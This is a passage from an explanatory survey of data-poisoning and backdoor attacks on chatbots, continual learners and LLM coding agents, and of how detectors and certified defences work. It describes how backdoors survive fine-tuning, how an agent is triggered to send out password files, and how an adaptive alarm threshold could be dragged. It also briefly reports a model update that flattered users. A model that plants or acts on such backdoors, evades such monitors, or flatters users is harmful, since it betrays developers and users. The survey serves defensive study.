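Reviewers can check the feedback itself, but only a sample of it. If 200 of a million votes are malicious and reviewers read 1% of the total, they will see two malicious votes on average and have a 13% chance of seeing none. They also have to recognise those two among 10,000 votes. A coin-flip prompt looks odd, but an attacker can vary the wording, and Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several versions worked about as well as using one.

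People can also try out an updated model before its release. Before OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in a small trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

Replacing public votes with selected raters keeps anonymous attackers out but gives insiders more influence. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) considers two colluding contributors, one playing the user and the other the expert, who plant a backdoor in the conversations they write as training data.

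*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that an organiser can skew a model's results, even when raters are honest and have equal workloads, by using their past ratings to decide who judges what. In one experiment, a model learned to score road hazards from 48 people's ratings of videos. By changing only the assignments, the organiser could raise the model's scores by 3.6 points out of 100 or lower them by 3.5. In one test on chatbot replies, the model marked 72% as unsafe instead of 16%, although the shift was below 10 percentage points in three other designs. In the video experiment, setting some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the organiser's influence.

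### Fixed test sets and checkable answers

Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new filter must classify accurately before release. The company can also run the old and new filters on the same live traffic and compare their results. These checks don't depend on who cast the votes, so fake accounts can't override them with votes. They would probably catch a campaign that changed how the filter treats common spam.

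Such tests are less likely to catch a narrow change. In the fictional-animal experiment, the poisoned model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o release also looked good, because none of them measured flattery. A patient attacker can choose a subject the tests are unlikely to cover, so the company should keep part of the test set secret and add questions about the subjects of recent votes.

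For some tasks, the company can replace votes with a program that checks whether a mathematics answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training leaves no outside preference labels to corrupt. The program still has to check everything that matters. The code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment that skips the security check can still fetch the right data, so it would pass a test of its output alone.

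## Poisoning neural networks that learn a sequence of tasks

Some neural networks learn new tasks one after another, unlike the spam filters and chatbots that learned from votes, which kept doing the same job. For example, an image classifier that recognizes ten kinds of animal may learn two more this month and another two the next. Someone who poisons the data for one of these steps can make the network forget earlier tasks, make it worse at learning later ones, or plant a backdoor that survives further training.

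### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that trains only on its newest task tends to get worse at earlier ones, because all the tasks share the same parameters and training on the new data does nothing to preserve their old values. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens even without an attacker.

Suppose a network has two weights, both at 0 after the first task. Moving them adds 9w₁² + w₂² to the error on that task, so the first weight matters much more. The error on the new task is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 1. Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5), and adds 2.5 to the error on the first task.

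One protection is a penalty on changing parameters that mattered before. The network then minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + λ(9w₁² + w₂²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, training ends near (0.09, 0.83), which nearly solves the new task and adds only about 0.76 to the old error. With λ = 10, it ends at (0.01, 0.09), and the network has learned almost nothing new. This is the stability–plasticity dilemma: a learner needs stability to keep old knowledge and plasticity to gain more, and a stronger penalty trades the second for the first.

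Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates each parameter's importance from how sharply the error on old tasks changes when that parameter changes. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes to the network's answers rather than to its parameters, using the old network's answers to the new images as extra training targets.

The other common protection is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them with the new data. The owner must be allowed to keep them, and an attacker may target the stored examples. Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, found significant weaknesses even when the attacker used unrelated data and saw only the model's final answers.

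### Making a network forget

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on networks that rely on penalties. The attacker has a copy of the network's current parameters and can alter the images for its next task, but has no data from earlier tasks and doesn't know which penalty the owner uses.

The attacker first makes substitutes for the missing data by adjusting artificial images until the network assigns them to its old classes. In a test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, attacks using the substitutes and attacks using the real images both caused forgetting of 28 to 29 percentage points, compared with 5.2 without an attack. Forgetting is the average fall in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them.

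The attacker then adds noise to every image in the new task and leaves the labels alone. If θ′ stands for the parameters after training on the altered images, the attacker chooses the noise to maximise

old-task error(θ′) − η × new-task error(θ′)

The number η sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping accuracy high on the newest task. A "reckless" attacker sets it to zero, while a "cautious" one tries to keep that accuracy high because they expect the owner to check it. Simulating a full training run for every candidate noise pattern would take too long, so the attacker looks only one training step ahead each time.

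Abbasi and colleagues tested five protective methods on three sets of small images, which they split into 10 or 20 tasks. They ran attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 0.3 limit, random noise alone often caused a lot of forgetting, so the 0.1 limit is the fairer test.

### Checking only the newest task

These are some results for the cautious attacker at the milder noise level. MAS and RWALK are penalty methods that estimate importance differently from EWC, and ANCL adds a helper network.

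| Images and method | Forgetting, in points | Accuracy on the newest task |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, RWALK | 14.1 → 25.9 | 40.6% → 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100, MAS | 1.8 → 5.8 | 62.6% → 61.4% |
| CIFAR-100, EWC | 5.2 → 9.5 | 68.3% → 58.8% |
| miniImageNet, EWC | 3.9 → 15.0 | 56.8% → 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ANCL | 0.1 → 0.9 | 81.5% → 61.7% |

The first row is the best case for the attacker. An owner who tested only the newest task would see 38.8% instead of 40.6%, while the earlier tasks lost almost 12 points more than without the attack. Random noise of the same size left the newest task at nearly the same level (39.6%) but hardly increased forgetting.

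This result was unusual, however. Across the 15 combinations of method and dataset, the cautious attack lowered accuracy on the newest task by 1.2, 1.8 and 5.2 points in three cases and by at least 8.4 points in the other twelve. Even in the best case, caution may not be the reason for the result, since the reckless attack caused as much forgetting there and left accuracy on the newest task at 44.2%, higher than with clean data.

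An owner may not notice a drop of 10 points in accuracy, because the task is new and there is no earlier score to compare it with. The test data may also come from the same source as the training data. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, point out that owners usually set aside part of the new data for validation, so the poison gets into both parts. In their experiments, poisoned networks reached reasonable accuracy on the poisoned validation sets but did much worse on clean images.

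Testing the model on old tasks would expose BrainWash, but this requires old data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) assumes that each task's data become inaccessible once the next task begins, so nobody can calculate the error over all tasks so far. Keeping even a small sample helps the owner a lot, because accuracy measured on 400 old images has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, small enough to reveal a 12-point fall.

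### Poisoning without seeing the model

BrainWash requires the network's parameters, which many data suppliers would never see. Pawlak and colleagues tested an attacker who had the data for only one task and no access to the network, and who blurred some of the images.

In one experiment, a network using LwF learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, in five tasks of two classes each. The attacker blurred every image of one class in the third task and left the other class sharp. The network could then tell the two classes apart by their sharpness instead of their content. The attack lowered accuracy at the end of training from 62.3% to 43.8% on the first two tasks, and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the last two, whose data were clean.

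The damage spread to other tasks because the network learned the tasks in sequence. When a network trained on all ten classes together, the same blurring harmed only the poisoned task. Replaying clean images from a store of 2,000 also protected the other tasks, keeping their accuracy within a point of normal. Pawlak and colleagues admit that this replay test favours the defender, because the attacker could poison only one task, so every stored image from earlier tasks was clean.

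The attacker also had to control nearly all the images in the chosen classes, because blurring 80% of them did far less damage than blurring them all. Getting that much control would be hard in a large dataset from many sources, but easier when a single supplier provides the data for a small task.

Pawlak and colleagues suggest saving the network before each task, testing it afterwards, and restoring the saved copy if the test detects poisoning. Their own test measures how much the network's internal signals have changed. At one setting, it detected 60% of the attacks that blurred half the classes and raised false alarms on about 2% of clean tasks.

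### Blocking a later task

An attacker may want to stop a network from learning something new, such as a new type of cancer in a medical classifier. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) calls data that do this "learning blockers". Kluss and Bunzel believed they were the first to study attacks on plasticity, a network's ability to learn new things, but Pawlak and colleagues had already measured harm to later tasks.

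Kluss and Bunzel tested six attacks in over 4,480 runs, half of them without an attack for comparison. The networks learned ten classes one at a time, either handwritten digits from MNIST or photographs from CIFAR-10. The digit tests used iCaRL, a replay method. The photograph tests also used ER-ACE, another replay method, and DER, which freezes the existing parts of the network and adds new ones for each class.

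The simplest attack gives every image in one step the label of a class that comes later. For example, the network learns pictures of 2s under the label "9", then learns real 9s under the same label. The attacker must control one step's data and know the name of a later class, but needs no access to the network. Accuracy on the later digit fell by up to 62 percentage points, and on the later photograph class by up to 40 points with DER. Replay may help the attacker, because the store of past examples can retain the mislabelled 2s.

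A second attack keeps the earlier label but swaps in images of the later class, so the network first learns to label 9s as "2". This cut accuracy on the later digit by up to 60 points and worked best when many steps separated the two digits. On photographs, the attack most clearly increased forgetting, by up to about 25 points. With DER, accuracy on the later class was no lower than usual.

Both attacks replace all of a step's labels or images, which anyone who looked at a few examples would notice. The other four attacks make small pixel changes, calculated with a copy of the network. Two of them alter the later class's own images, so the later task is no longer clean. These two reduced accuracy on that class to almost zero in most tests.

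The remaining two come closest to a hidden learning blocker, because they slightly alter an earlier class and leave the later one untouched. Their results were weak:

- One pulled the earlier images towards the later class. It had no clear effect on DER and slightly reduced accuracy in five of eight tests with ER-ACE. With iCaRL, the later class did better in five of eight.
- The other pushed the two classes apart. It reduced accuracy on the later class by up to about 10 points in some tests and raised it sharply in a few others.

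Kluss and Bunzel argue that learning blockers are hard to detect because the damage falls on a task that the network hasn't seen. But the second of these attacks also cut accuracy on the altered class by up to 70 points, so testing the current task on clean data would have revealed it. The experiments show that mislabelling a whole step can block a later one, but they give much less support for a subtle version of the attack. Kluss and Bunzel also kept the order of the classes fixed, so some of the variation may come from which classes were neighbours.

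### When the failure comes later

A poisoned update can leave a network apparently healthy until a later, harmless update makes it fail. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, demonstrated this on a network that kept learning the same ten classes. Their attack uses a basic fact about gradient descent. If the network takes a small training step on batch A, its error on other data B changes by approximately

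−β × (g_A · g_B)

Here β is the step size, g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two errors, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Learning A also helps with B if the two gradients point in similar directions, but harms B if they point in opposite directions.

The attacker picks a future batch and slowly shifts the parameters until learning that batch harms performance on everything else. In the main experiment, a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data, then on slightly altered images for two more, after which its accuracy was still 82.09%. One update on a clean batch of 100 images then cut it to 27.66%. By comparison, poisoning a single batch directly cut accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%.

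This attacker has to know the network's parameters at every step and which batch will arrive later, so few outsiders could carry it out. But the attack would badly mislead an investigator, because the batch that caused the collapse contains nothing false. Restoring the version from just before the collapse would bring back a network that still fails on the same batch. The signed history of updates helps only if the owner goes back at least 1,000 updates.

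A backdoor can also stay inactive until a user makes a legitimate change to the network. In *Incremental Learning, Incremental Backdoor Threats*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker publishes a network for others to download and extend with new classes. The trigger lowers the scores of all existing classes by the same amount. Suppose an image normally scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and the trigger subtracts 10 from both. The scores become −5 and −7, so the network still classifies the image as "cat". Once a user has added the class "fox", the same image might score 0 for "fox", and the network would then classify it as "fox".

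A tester would have to look at the downloaded network's raw scores to find this backdoor, even if they knew the trigger. The trigger doesn't change the network's answers. It doesn't change the probabilities either, because the standard formula for calculating them depends only on the differences between scores.

### Backdoors that fade

Later training may also erase a backdoor if the attacker poisons the model only once. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) measured how long backdoors last. They trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then updated them up to 15 times, rotating the digits or shifting the colours a little further each time to imitate changing data. The attacker usually poisoned 10% of the data, either in the initial training or in the first update, and had no access to the model.

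The three types of backdoor tested all weakened with each clean update, while ordinary accuracy stayed level. Backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than those from an update. Backdoors faded faster when the data changed more or when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was higher. But simply raising the learning rate could cut ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60%. Raising it sharply and then lowering it within each update worked much better. In most cases, this pushed the backdoor's success rate below 50% after one update, and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 91% after 15 updates.

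Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean training removes a backdoor, but only for a simplified kind of model and for data that don't change. The proof suggests that a backdoor planted with more poison takes longer to remove. In the real networks, adding poison beyond a certain point made the backdoor fade sooner, so the theory doesn't fully describe them.

Backdoors don't always fade with further training. The trigger in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* survived it almost intact. The amount of training, the learning rate and the data all affect the result, so an owner can't assume that routine updates will remove a backdoor.

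### Backdoors built to last

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, also found that ordinary backdoors faded, typically within two or three new tasks. They then looked at which parts of a network change least. The 200 units that mattered most to a network's first task changed by an average of 0.05 during later training, compared with 0.36 for 200 random units.

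They built a backdoor on these stable units. The attacker controls the training of one task, finds the units that most affect the error on that task, and ties the trigger to some of them. Everyone else trains the later tasks honestly. In the main tests, the trigger was a 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of 5% of the first task's images.

The backdoor worked about 90% of the time on average across six learning methods, two network designs and three sets of tasks. It also worked 90% of the time in a typical case, a ResNet-18 network with LwF on CIFAR-10, where it reduced accuracy on normal inputs from 88% to 83%. In the same setting, three ordinary backdoors worked 73% to 75% of the time on average over the five tasks, and their success rate fell as the network learned more. A second version of the attack, in which the attacker tampers with the training code for every task, did slightly better.

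These attackers need far more access than Li's attackers, who could only add data. The tasks were also easy. In most image tests, the network only had to choose between two classes at a time. But the backdoor also worked on text. Guo and colleagues made a language model classify hockey posts as baseball posts when the posts contained the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford. The trigger still worked 85% of the time after the last of ten tasks.

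Protections against forgetting can help a backdoor survive. Penalty methods hold important parameters in place, and those parameters may carry the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that such protections made backdoors in language models more persistent.

Their own attack uses the relationship between gradients that Pang and colleagues exploited, but in the opposite way. The attacker searches for trigger text whose gradient points in much the same direction as the normal task's gradient, so that ordinary training tends to reinforce the backdoor. On a task of judging the sentiment of short texts, an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20 to the normal gradient, where 1 means the same direction, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean training. The success rate of a trigger with a similarity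 of 0.60 stayed at 100%. The simple formula predicts some reinforcement even at 0.20, so the formula is only a rough guide over a whole training run.

### Backdoors in coding agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from small networks and tiny images. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested language models that work as software engineers. The attacker supplies a starting model that contains a backdoor, and a developer unaware of it trains the model further. The backdoor makes the model try to send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a certain comment appears in the code or the task description.

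The developer first trained the model on 5,000 examples of good work and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software faults. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked every time. Zhan and colleagues also built a stronger version, which they trained further before release to better withstand the developer's updates. The attacker knew what kind of work the model would do but never saw the developer's data.

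| Model | Ordinary backdoor after training on examples | After reinforcement learning | Stronger backdoor after training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little. Training on good examples removed most of the ordinary backdoor, as Li and colleagues would have expected, but reinforcement learning did almost nothing to the rest. None of the models tried to send the file in the 100 cases without the trigger.

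A careful developer could have noticed that something was wrong with the largest model. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard software test, but the versions with a backdoor solved only 6.7% and 5.3%. A developer would not have seen such a drop with the 7-billion-parameter model, because the original solved none of the tasks and the altered versions solved a few.

Li and colleagues counted a backdoor as gone once it worked less than half the time, but a much lower rate may be enough to steal a password. An attacker can put the comment in many files and needs only one success. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at a 20% success rate would have an 89% chance of working at least once, and ten attempts at 8% would have a 57% chance.

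## Detecting a poisoned update by comparing consecutive tasks

An owner who has kept no old data can't measure forgetting, and accuracy on the newest task may look normal after a poisoned update. The owner can still keep the last few versions of the model. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan worked out when those versions are enough to expose an attack, and which attacks can defeat any learner of the kind they studied.

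### The update rule

Their theory covers learners that balance the new task against the previous model. For task t, the learner picks the parameters w that minimise

average loss on task t + ½ (w − wₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (w − wₜ₋₁)

The first part measures how badly w fits the new data. The second is a squared distance from the previous model, wₜ₋₁, and the matrix Hₜ sets how heavily it penalizes movement in each direction. EWC fits this pattern because it penalizes changes to important parameters more heavily, but methods that replay stored examples do not fit it.

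A model with one parameter shows how the rule behaves. Suppose it estimates the normal temperature of a machine, and each task is one day's readings, with average yₜ. If the loss is ½(w − yₜ)², the rule becomes

wₜ = c·wₜ₋₁ + (1 − c)·yₜ, with c = H/(1 + H)

With H = 1, c is one half, and the new estimate lies halfway between the old estimate and the day's average. A larger H keeps the estimate closer to its old value.

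### Three properties of an attack

Hu and Duan ask whether a model's error shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks, T, grows. They assume a strong attacker who knows the current model and the new data, and they classify attacks in three ways:

- **Frequency.** The attacker poisons K tasks. An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, for example one task in ten, and infrequent if K stays below some fixed number however long the learning goes on.
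- **Magnitude.** M limits the average squared size of the changes to a poisoned task. An attack is unbounded if M grows at least as fast as T, and bounded if it grows more slowly.
- **Pattern.** A shifted attack changes the mean of the data, such as by adding 20 degrees to every reading. An unshifted attack adds noise that averages out to zero.

The answer depends on the combination:

| Frequency | Magnitude | Pattern | Result |
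|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee that the error vanishes |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee that the error vanishes |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error vanishes with a check on consecutive tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | Error vanishes, and a better choice of Hₜ speeds this up |

### Why a persistent shift defeats the learner

The first two rows come from an impossibility theorem, which shows that in some learning problems no choice of Hₜ can guarantee convergence against these attacks. The proof needs only one parameter.

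Suppose an attacker adds a fixed amount Δ to every task. If the model starts with an error of e₀, its average error after T tasks is

Δ + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(e₀ − Δ)

If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the model's starting error disappears, but the poisoning leaves it wrong by Δ. Otherwise, some of the starting error remains even without an attack, so the model doesn't learn properly from honest data.

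In the temperature example, a reading of 70 degrees every day could come from a machine at 50 degrees and an attacker who adds 20, or from a machine that really runs at 70. No method that sees only the readings can tell these cases apart. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, had already found that existing detectors of data change couldn't separate real changes from malicious ones. They built a detector that better resists poisoned examples, but even a perfect one would need outside evidence here, such as a second thermometer.

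The proof assumes the attacker poisons every task, the extreme case of poisoning a fixed share. If the attacker poisons only 10% of tasks, the type of learner matters. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that one corrupted point can move an average arbitrarily far but has a limited effect on a median. Suppose honest daily averages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the attacker adds 10 degrees to a tenth of them. The overall average rises by 1 degree and the median by only about 0.14. So a learner that stored each day's result and took the median would do much better than the update rule, though its error wouldn't vanish.

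The theorem's other case is noise without a shift. Averaging T tasks with equal weights divides the variance of the noise by T, and any other weighting leaves more variance. But if the attacker increases the variance in proportion to T, the variance of the average stays constant. For example, the average has a variance of 1 whether the noise has a variance of 100 in each of 100 tasks or 10,000 in each of 10,000 tasks.

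### Is a large update an attack or a correction?

When attacks are infrequent, the learner could try to find and reject the poisoned tasks. The obvious test, rejecting any update that moves the parameters too far, can reject clean updates.

Suppose the owner of the temperature model rejects any update of more than 4 degrees. An attacker moves the estimate from 50 to 62 over four days, by 3 degrees a day. The next day's readings are honest and average 50, which would move the estimate back by 6 degrees. The owner rejects that update and every honest one after it.

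Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma. A large update may come from an attack on a healthy model, or from a legitimate task that corrects damage from earlier attacks. The size of the update depends on the model's previous state, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

### The task-to-task score

Their solution combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the older history:

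dₜ = ‖Pₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − Qₜ(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)‖

The learner calculates the matrices Pₜ and Qₜ from Hₜ, Hₜ₋₁ and the curvature of the loss on both tasks, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. It chooses Pₜ and Qₜ to cancel the influence of wₜ₋₂, the model before both tasks.

For the temperature model, the score simplifies to

dₜ = |(wₜ − wₜ₋₁) − c(wₜ₋₁ − wₜ₋₂)| / (1 − c)

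Substituting the update rule reduces this to |yₜ − yₜ₋₁|, the difference between the two days' averages. The table shows what happens with c = ½ when an attacker poisons the second of four days and nobody acts on the score:

| Day | Day's average | Estimate | Update | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | – |
| 2 (poisoned) | 70 | 60 | +10 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | −5 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 52.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

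The updates on days 3 and 4 are not poisoned, but the attack still affects their size. The score returns to zero on day 4 because day 4 matches day 3.

In this example the owner could compare 70 with 50 directly. A neural network's task has no such single average, so the score estimates the difference from three saved models and the curvature. The estimate is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression, and approximate for most neural networks.

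The full calculation also requires the learner to keep about 3p² numbers in memory for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a million parameters. Hu and Duan suggest keeping only the curvature along each separate parameter, which reduces the storage to a few numbers per parameter but ignores how the parameters interact.

### The alarm and the return

In the practical version, the learner raises an alarm when the score reaches a set multiple of its recent average. A high score shows that two tasks disagree but not which one is poisoned. On day 2, a score of 20 could mean the attacker raised that day's readings or lowered the previous day's. The learner therefore discards both updates and returns to wₜ₋₂.

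For the mathematical guarantee, Hu and Duan replace the recent average with a calculated threshold. They choose it so that, over the whole run, the probability of any false alarm between two honest tasks is at most ε. With this threshold, they derive a limit on the final error:

error = O(K² / (εT))

The error here is the average squared distance between the final parameters and the true ones. K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. The O means the limit is this fraction times a constant, which depends on the data and the ordinary noise. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the limit, while having ten times as many tasks overall cuts it to a tenth. Reducing ε from 5% to 1% makes the limit five times as large, because a learner that raises fewer false alarms also lets more poison through.

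The proof assumes linear regression and an attacker who changes only the labels. It also assumes that one set of true parameters fits every task, so the relationship between inputs and clean labels never changes. The learner needs the label noise level and a particular Hₜ that weights old and new examples equally. This equal weighting makes it similar to the anomaly detector that retains all past data, which was hard for an attacker to shift but slow to adapt.

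### A threshold that loosens

The calculated threshold grows with the square root of T, because a longer run gives ordinary noise more chances to cause a false alarm. In the temperature example, with a standard deviation of 1 degree and ε = 5%, the threshold is about 63 degrees for 100 tasks and 632 degrees for 10,000. Both thresholds would allow a 60-degree jump, which few owners would consider normal.

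The limit on the error still shrinks in a longer run because each task counts for less. Ten poisoned tasks just below the threshold could move the average by about 6.3 degrees after 100 tasks, but by only 0.63 degrees after 10,000. These figures apply to the final model. A poisoned task near the start has a much larger effect on the model people use before the run ends.

The threshold is so loose because it allows for benign noise with any distribution. If the noise follows a bell curve, thresholds of about 4.9 and 6.5 degrees are enough for the same two runs. For this kind of noise, Hu and Duan prove a tighter version whose threshold grows very slowly with T.

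### Two poisoned tasks in a row

The one-parameter case also points to a gap in the guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds 20 degrees on each of the first two days. Starting from 50, the estimate rises to 60 and then 65, and the score is zero because the two days match. On day 3 the honest average is 50, so the score rises to 20 and triggers the alarm. The learner discards days 2 and 3 and returns to 60, which still includes the first day's poison.

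If the learner weights all tasks equally, one surviving poisoned task adds about Δ/T to the final error in the estimate. An unbounded attacker can make Δ grow as fast as T, and then the error never vanishes. The proof covers how a poisoned task raises the next score, but not how a second poisoned task could cancel that rise. The guarantee therefore seems to need a further condition, such as that poisoned tasks are never consecutive.

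The same weakness can appear after an alarm, because the learner then has only one saved model and must complete two more updates before it can calculate another score. If the machine's temperature rises permanently to 70, the learner raises one alarm, discards two days and then accepts the new level. This is useful when the change is real, but the learner also accepts the false level if an attacker keeps adding 20 degrees.

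The comparison also covers only the features that both tasks share, so poison that affects other features can change the model without raising the score. The proof deals with this by assuming that the attacker doesn't know what the next task will contain. A supplier who knows that pictures of lorries will follow pictures of cats might be able to target features that the two tasks don't share.

### Tests on images

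Hu and Duan tested the check on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. They shuffled the 50,000 training images in each set, split them into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of the tasks. The check raised an alarm when a score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores.

For CIFAR-100, a pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and the learner trained only a linear layer on top of them. The attacker added 10 to all 768. For CIFAR-10, the learner trained a small network from scratch. The check flagged every attack on both datasets.

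Accuracy on CIFAR-100 gave little sign of the attacks. With the check, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, while EWC and iCaRL learned more slowly without the check. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less stable under attack, which the researchers attribute to the lack of pretrained features.

These tests were easy in two ways. Adding 10 to every feature is a crude attack, and an owner could probably have found it by comparing each feature's average with its value in the previous task. More importantly, all 100 tasks were random samples of the same images, so the distribution of the clean data never changed. The tests show that the score can reveal a large, sudden shift between otherwise similar tasks, but not whether it can tell an attack from a legitimate change.

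After an alarm, the program also returned to the model from just before the current task, whereas the published procedure returns to the one before that. The experiments therefore didn't measure the effect of discarding two updates after each alarm.

### The cost of false alarms

Pawlak and colleagues tested their detector on a harder problem, in which each task introduced new classes. The detector sets its threshold from a clean task near the start and then keeps it fixed. Making it sensitive enough to catch 80% rather than 60% of the attacks that blurred half the classes raised false alarms from about 2% to 20% of clean tasks. If eight tasks in every 100 are poisoned, as in their test, the more sensitive setting would produce about 25 alarms, about 18 of them false.

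A false alarm under Hu and Duan's procedure can make the learner discard two honest updates. An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose by poisoning every second task. Each alarm would then discard one poisoned update and one honest one, and the learner would never make progress. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks this frequent, but someone who only wants to stop a model from improving might use one.

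### Dragging the alarm

The practical alarm also learns from recent data, so an attacker might be able to shift it through that data. This is an inference from the procedure, which Hu and Duan did not test against such an attack.

Suppose the last five scores were all 1, which puts the alarm threshold at 2.5. The attacker poisons the next four tasks to produce scores of 2.4, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.8. Each score is just below the threshold at the time, and the threshold rises to 8.25 by the end. Because the score measures only the change from one task to the next, the attacker can make all four changes in the same direction. Ignoring ordinary noise, the fourth task would then be 15.5 units from the honest value without having triggered an alarm.

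*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar attack on a detector that learned normal network traffic from past measurements. An attacker who increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks had a 50% chance of hiding a later attack. An attacker can't gradually shift a fixed threshold in this way, but the threshold may become outdated as honest data change.

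Comparing consecutive tasks can also miss repeated patterns. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that a detector comparing two adjacent sliding windows misses any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. This was useful in a water network, where a one-week window ignored the weekly cycle of demand and mainly detected a leak. But if each of a learner's tasks covers one week, false data that arrive every Monday would affect all the tasks alike.

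### Limiting frequent noise

Rejecting tasks doesn't help when most of them contain some poison. For frequent, bounded noise without a shift, Hu and Duan instead choose Hₜ to make the model less sensitive. Such noise eventually averages out, but an attacker can slow this down by concentrating the noise where it moves the parameters most.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and each task carries 100 times as much information about the second as about the first. If g is the amount of information and c is the share of the old value that the learner keeps, label noise with variance M adds

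M(1 − c)² / g

to the squared error in that parameter. With c = ½ for both, this is 0.25M for the first parameter (g = 1) and 0.0025M for the second (g = 100). The attacker would put all the noise into the first. If the learner raises c for the first parameter to 0.9, the damage there falls to 0.01M. In exchange, 90% of any existing error in that parameter survives each update, rather than 50%.

The defence solves this trade-off before each update, assuming the attacker will choose the worst noise within the limit M. It protects the most sensitive directions more strongly until the attacker gains equally from each of them. Hu and Duan proved that this reduces the error faster than an EWC-style rule, but only for a special case where the set of protected directions stays the same.

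In a simulation with eight parameters and ten tasks, the defence reduced the error faster than the EWC-style rule did. On CIFAR-100, with an attacker who could add noise to every task, it learned faster and lost less accuracy than ordinary EWC. iCaRL did worst, although its stored images had given it an advantage over EWC when the attacks were rare and shifted. An owner would so need some idea of the likely attack before choosing between these methods.

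The defence also depends on the attacker's noise averaging to zero. An attacker who can poison every task has no obvious reason to meet that condition, since adding a small constant shift would leave a permanent error. No choice of Hₜ can remove that error without also preventing the model from learning.

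## Certified limits on what poisoned training data can do

Hu and Duan's score is meant to identify poisoned tasks, but a patient attacker may be able to stay below its threshold. An owner can instead accept that some poison will get in and prove that it can't do much harm. The proof, called a certificate, relies on an assumption about the attacker, such as that they control at most 1% of the training examples. It bounds the harm from every attack that fits the assumption, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

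### Two training runs, one of them poisoned

Logistic regression is a linear classifier like the two-sensor alarm, but it also turns each score into a probability. Treat b as the weight of an extra input that never changes, so that the score is simply w·x. If the label y is +1 or −1, the loss on one example is

ln(1 + e^(−y·(w·x)))

The gradient of this loss is the input x multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If the learner shrinks every input to a length of at most 1, no example can have a gradient longer than 1.

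Suppose the learner takes 100 examples at a time, averages their gradients and moves the weights by 0.01 times the average. One example can then move the weights by at most 0.01/100, or 0.0001.

Two training runs start from the same weights. One uses only honest data, and in the other an attacker has replaced one example in every batch. At each step, the false example moves the weights by up to 0.0001, and the honest example it replaced might have moved them 0.0001 in the opposite direction. The replacement therefore adds at most 0.0002 per step to the distance between the runs, or at most 2.0 over 10,000 steps.

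This addition is valid only if the other 99 examples don't push the runs further apart. They are the same in both runs, but they now act on different weights. Two conditions keep them from widening the gap.

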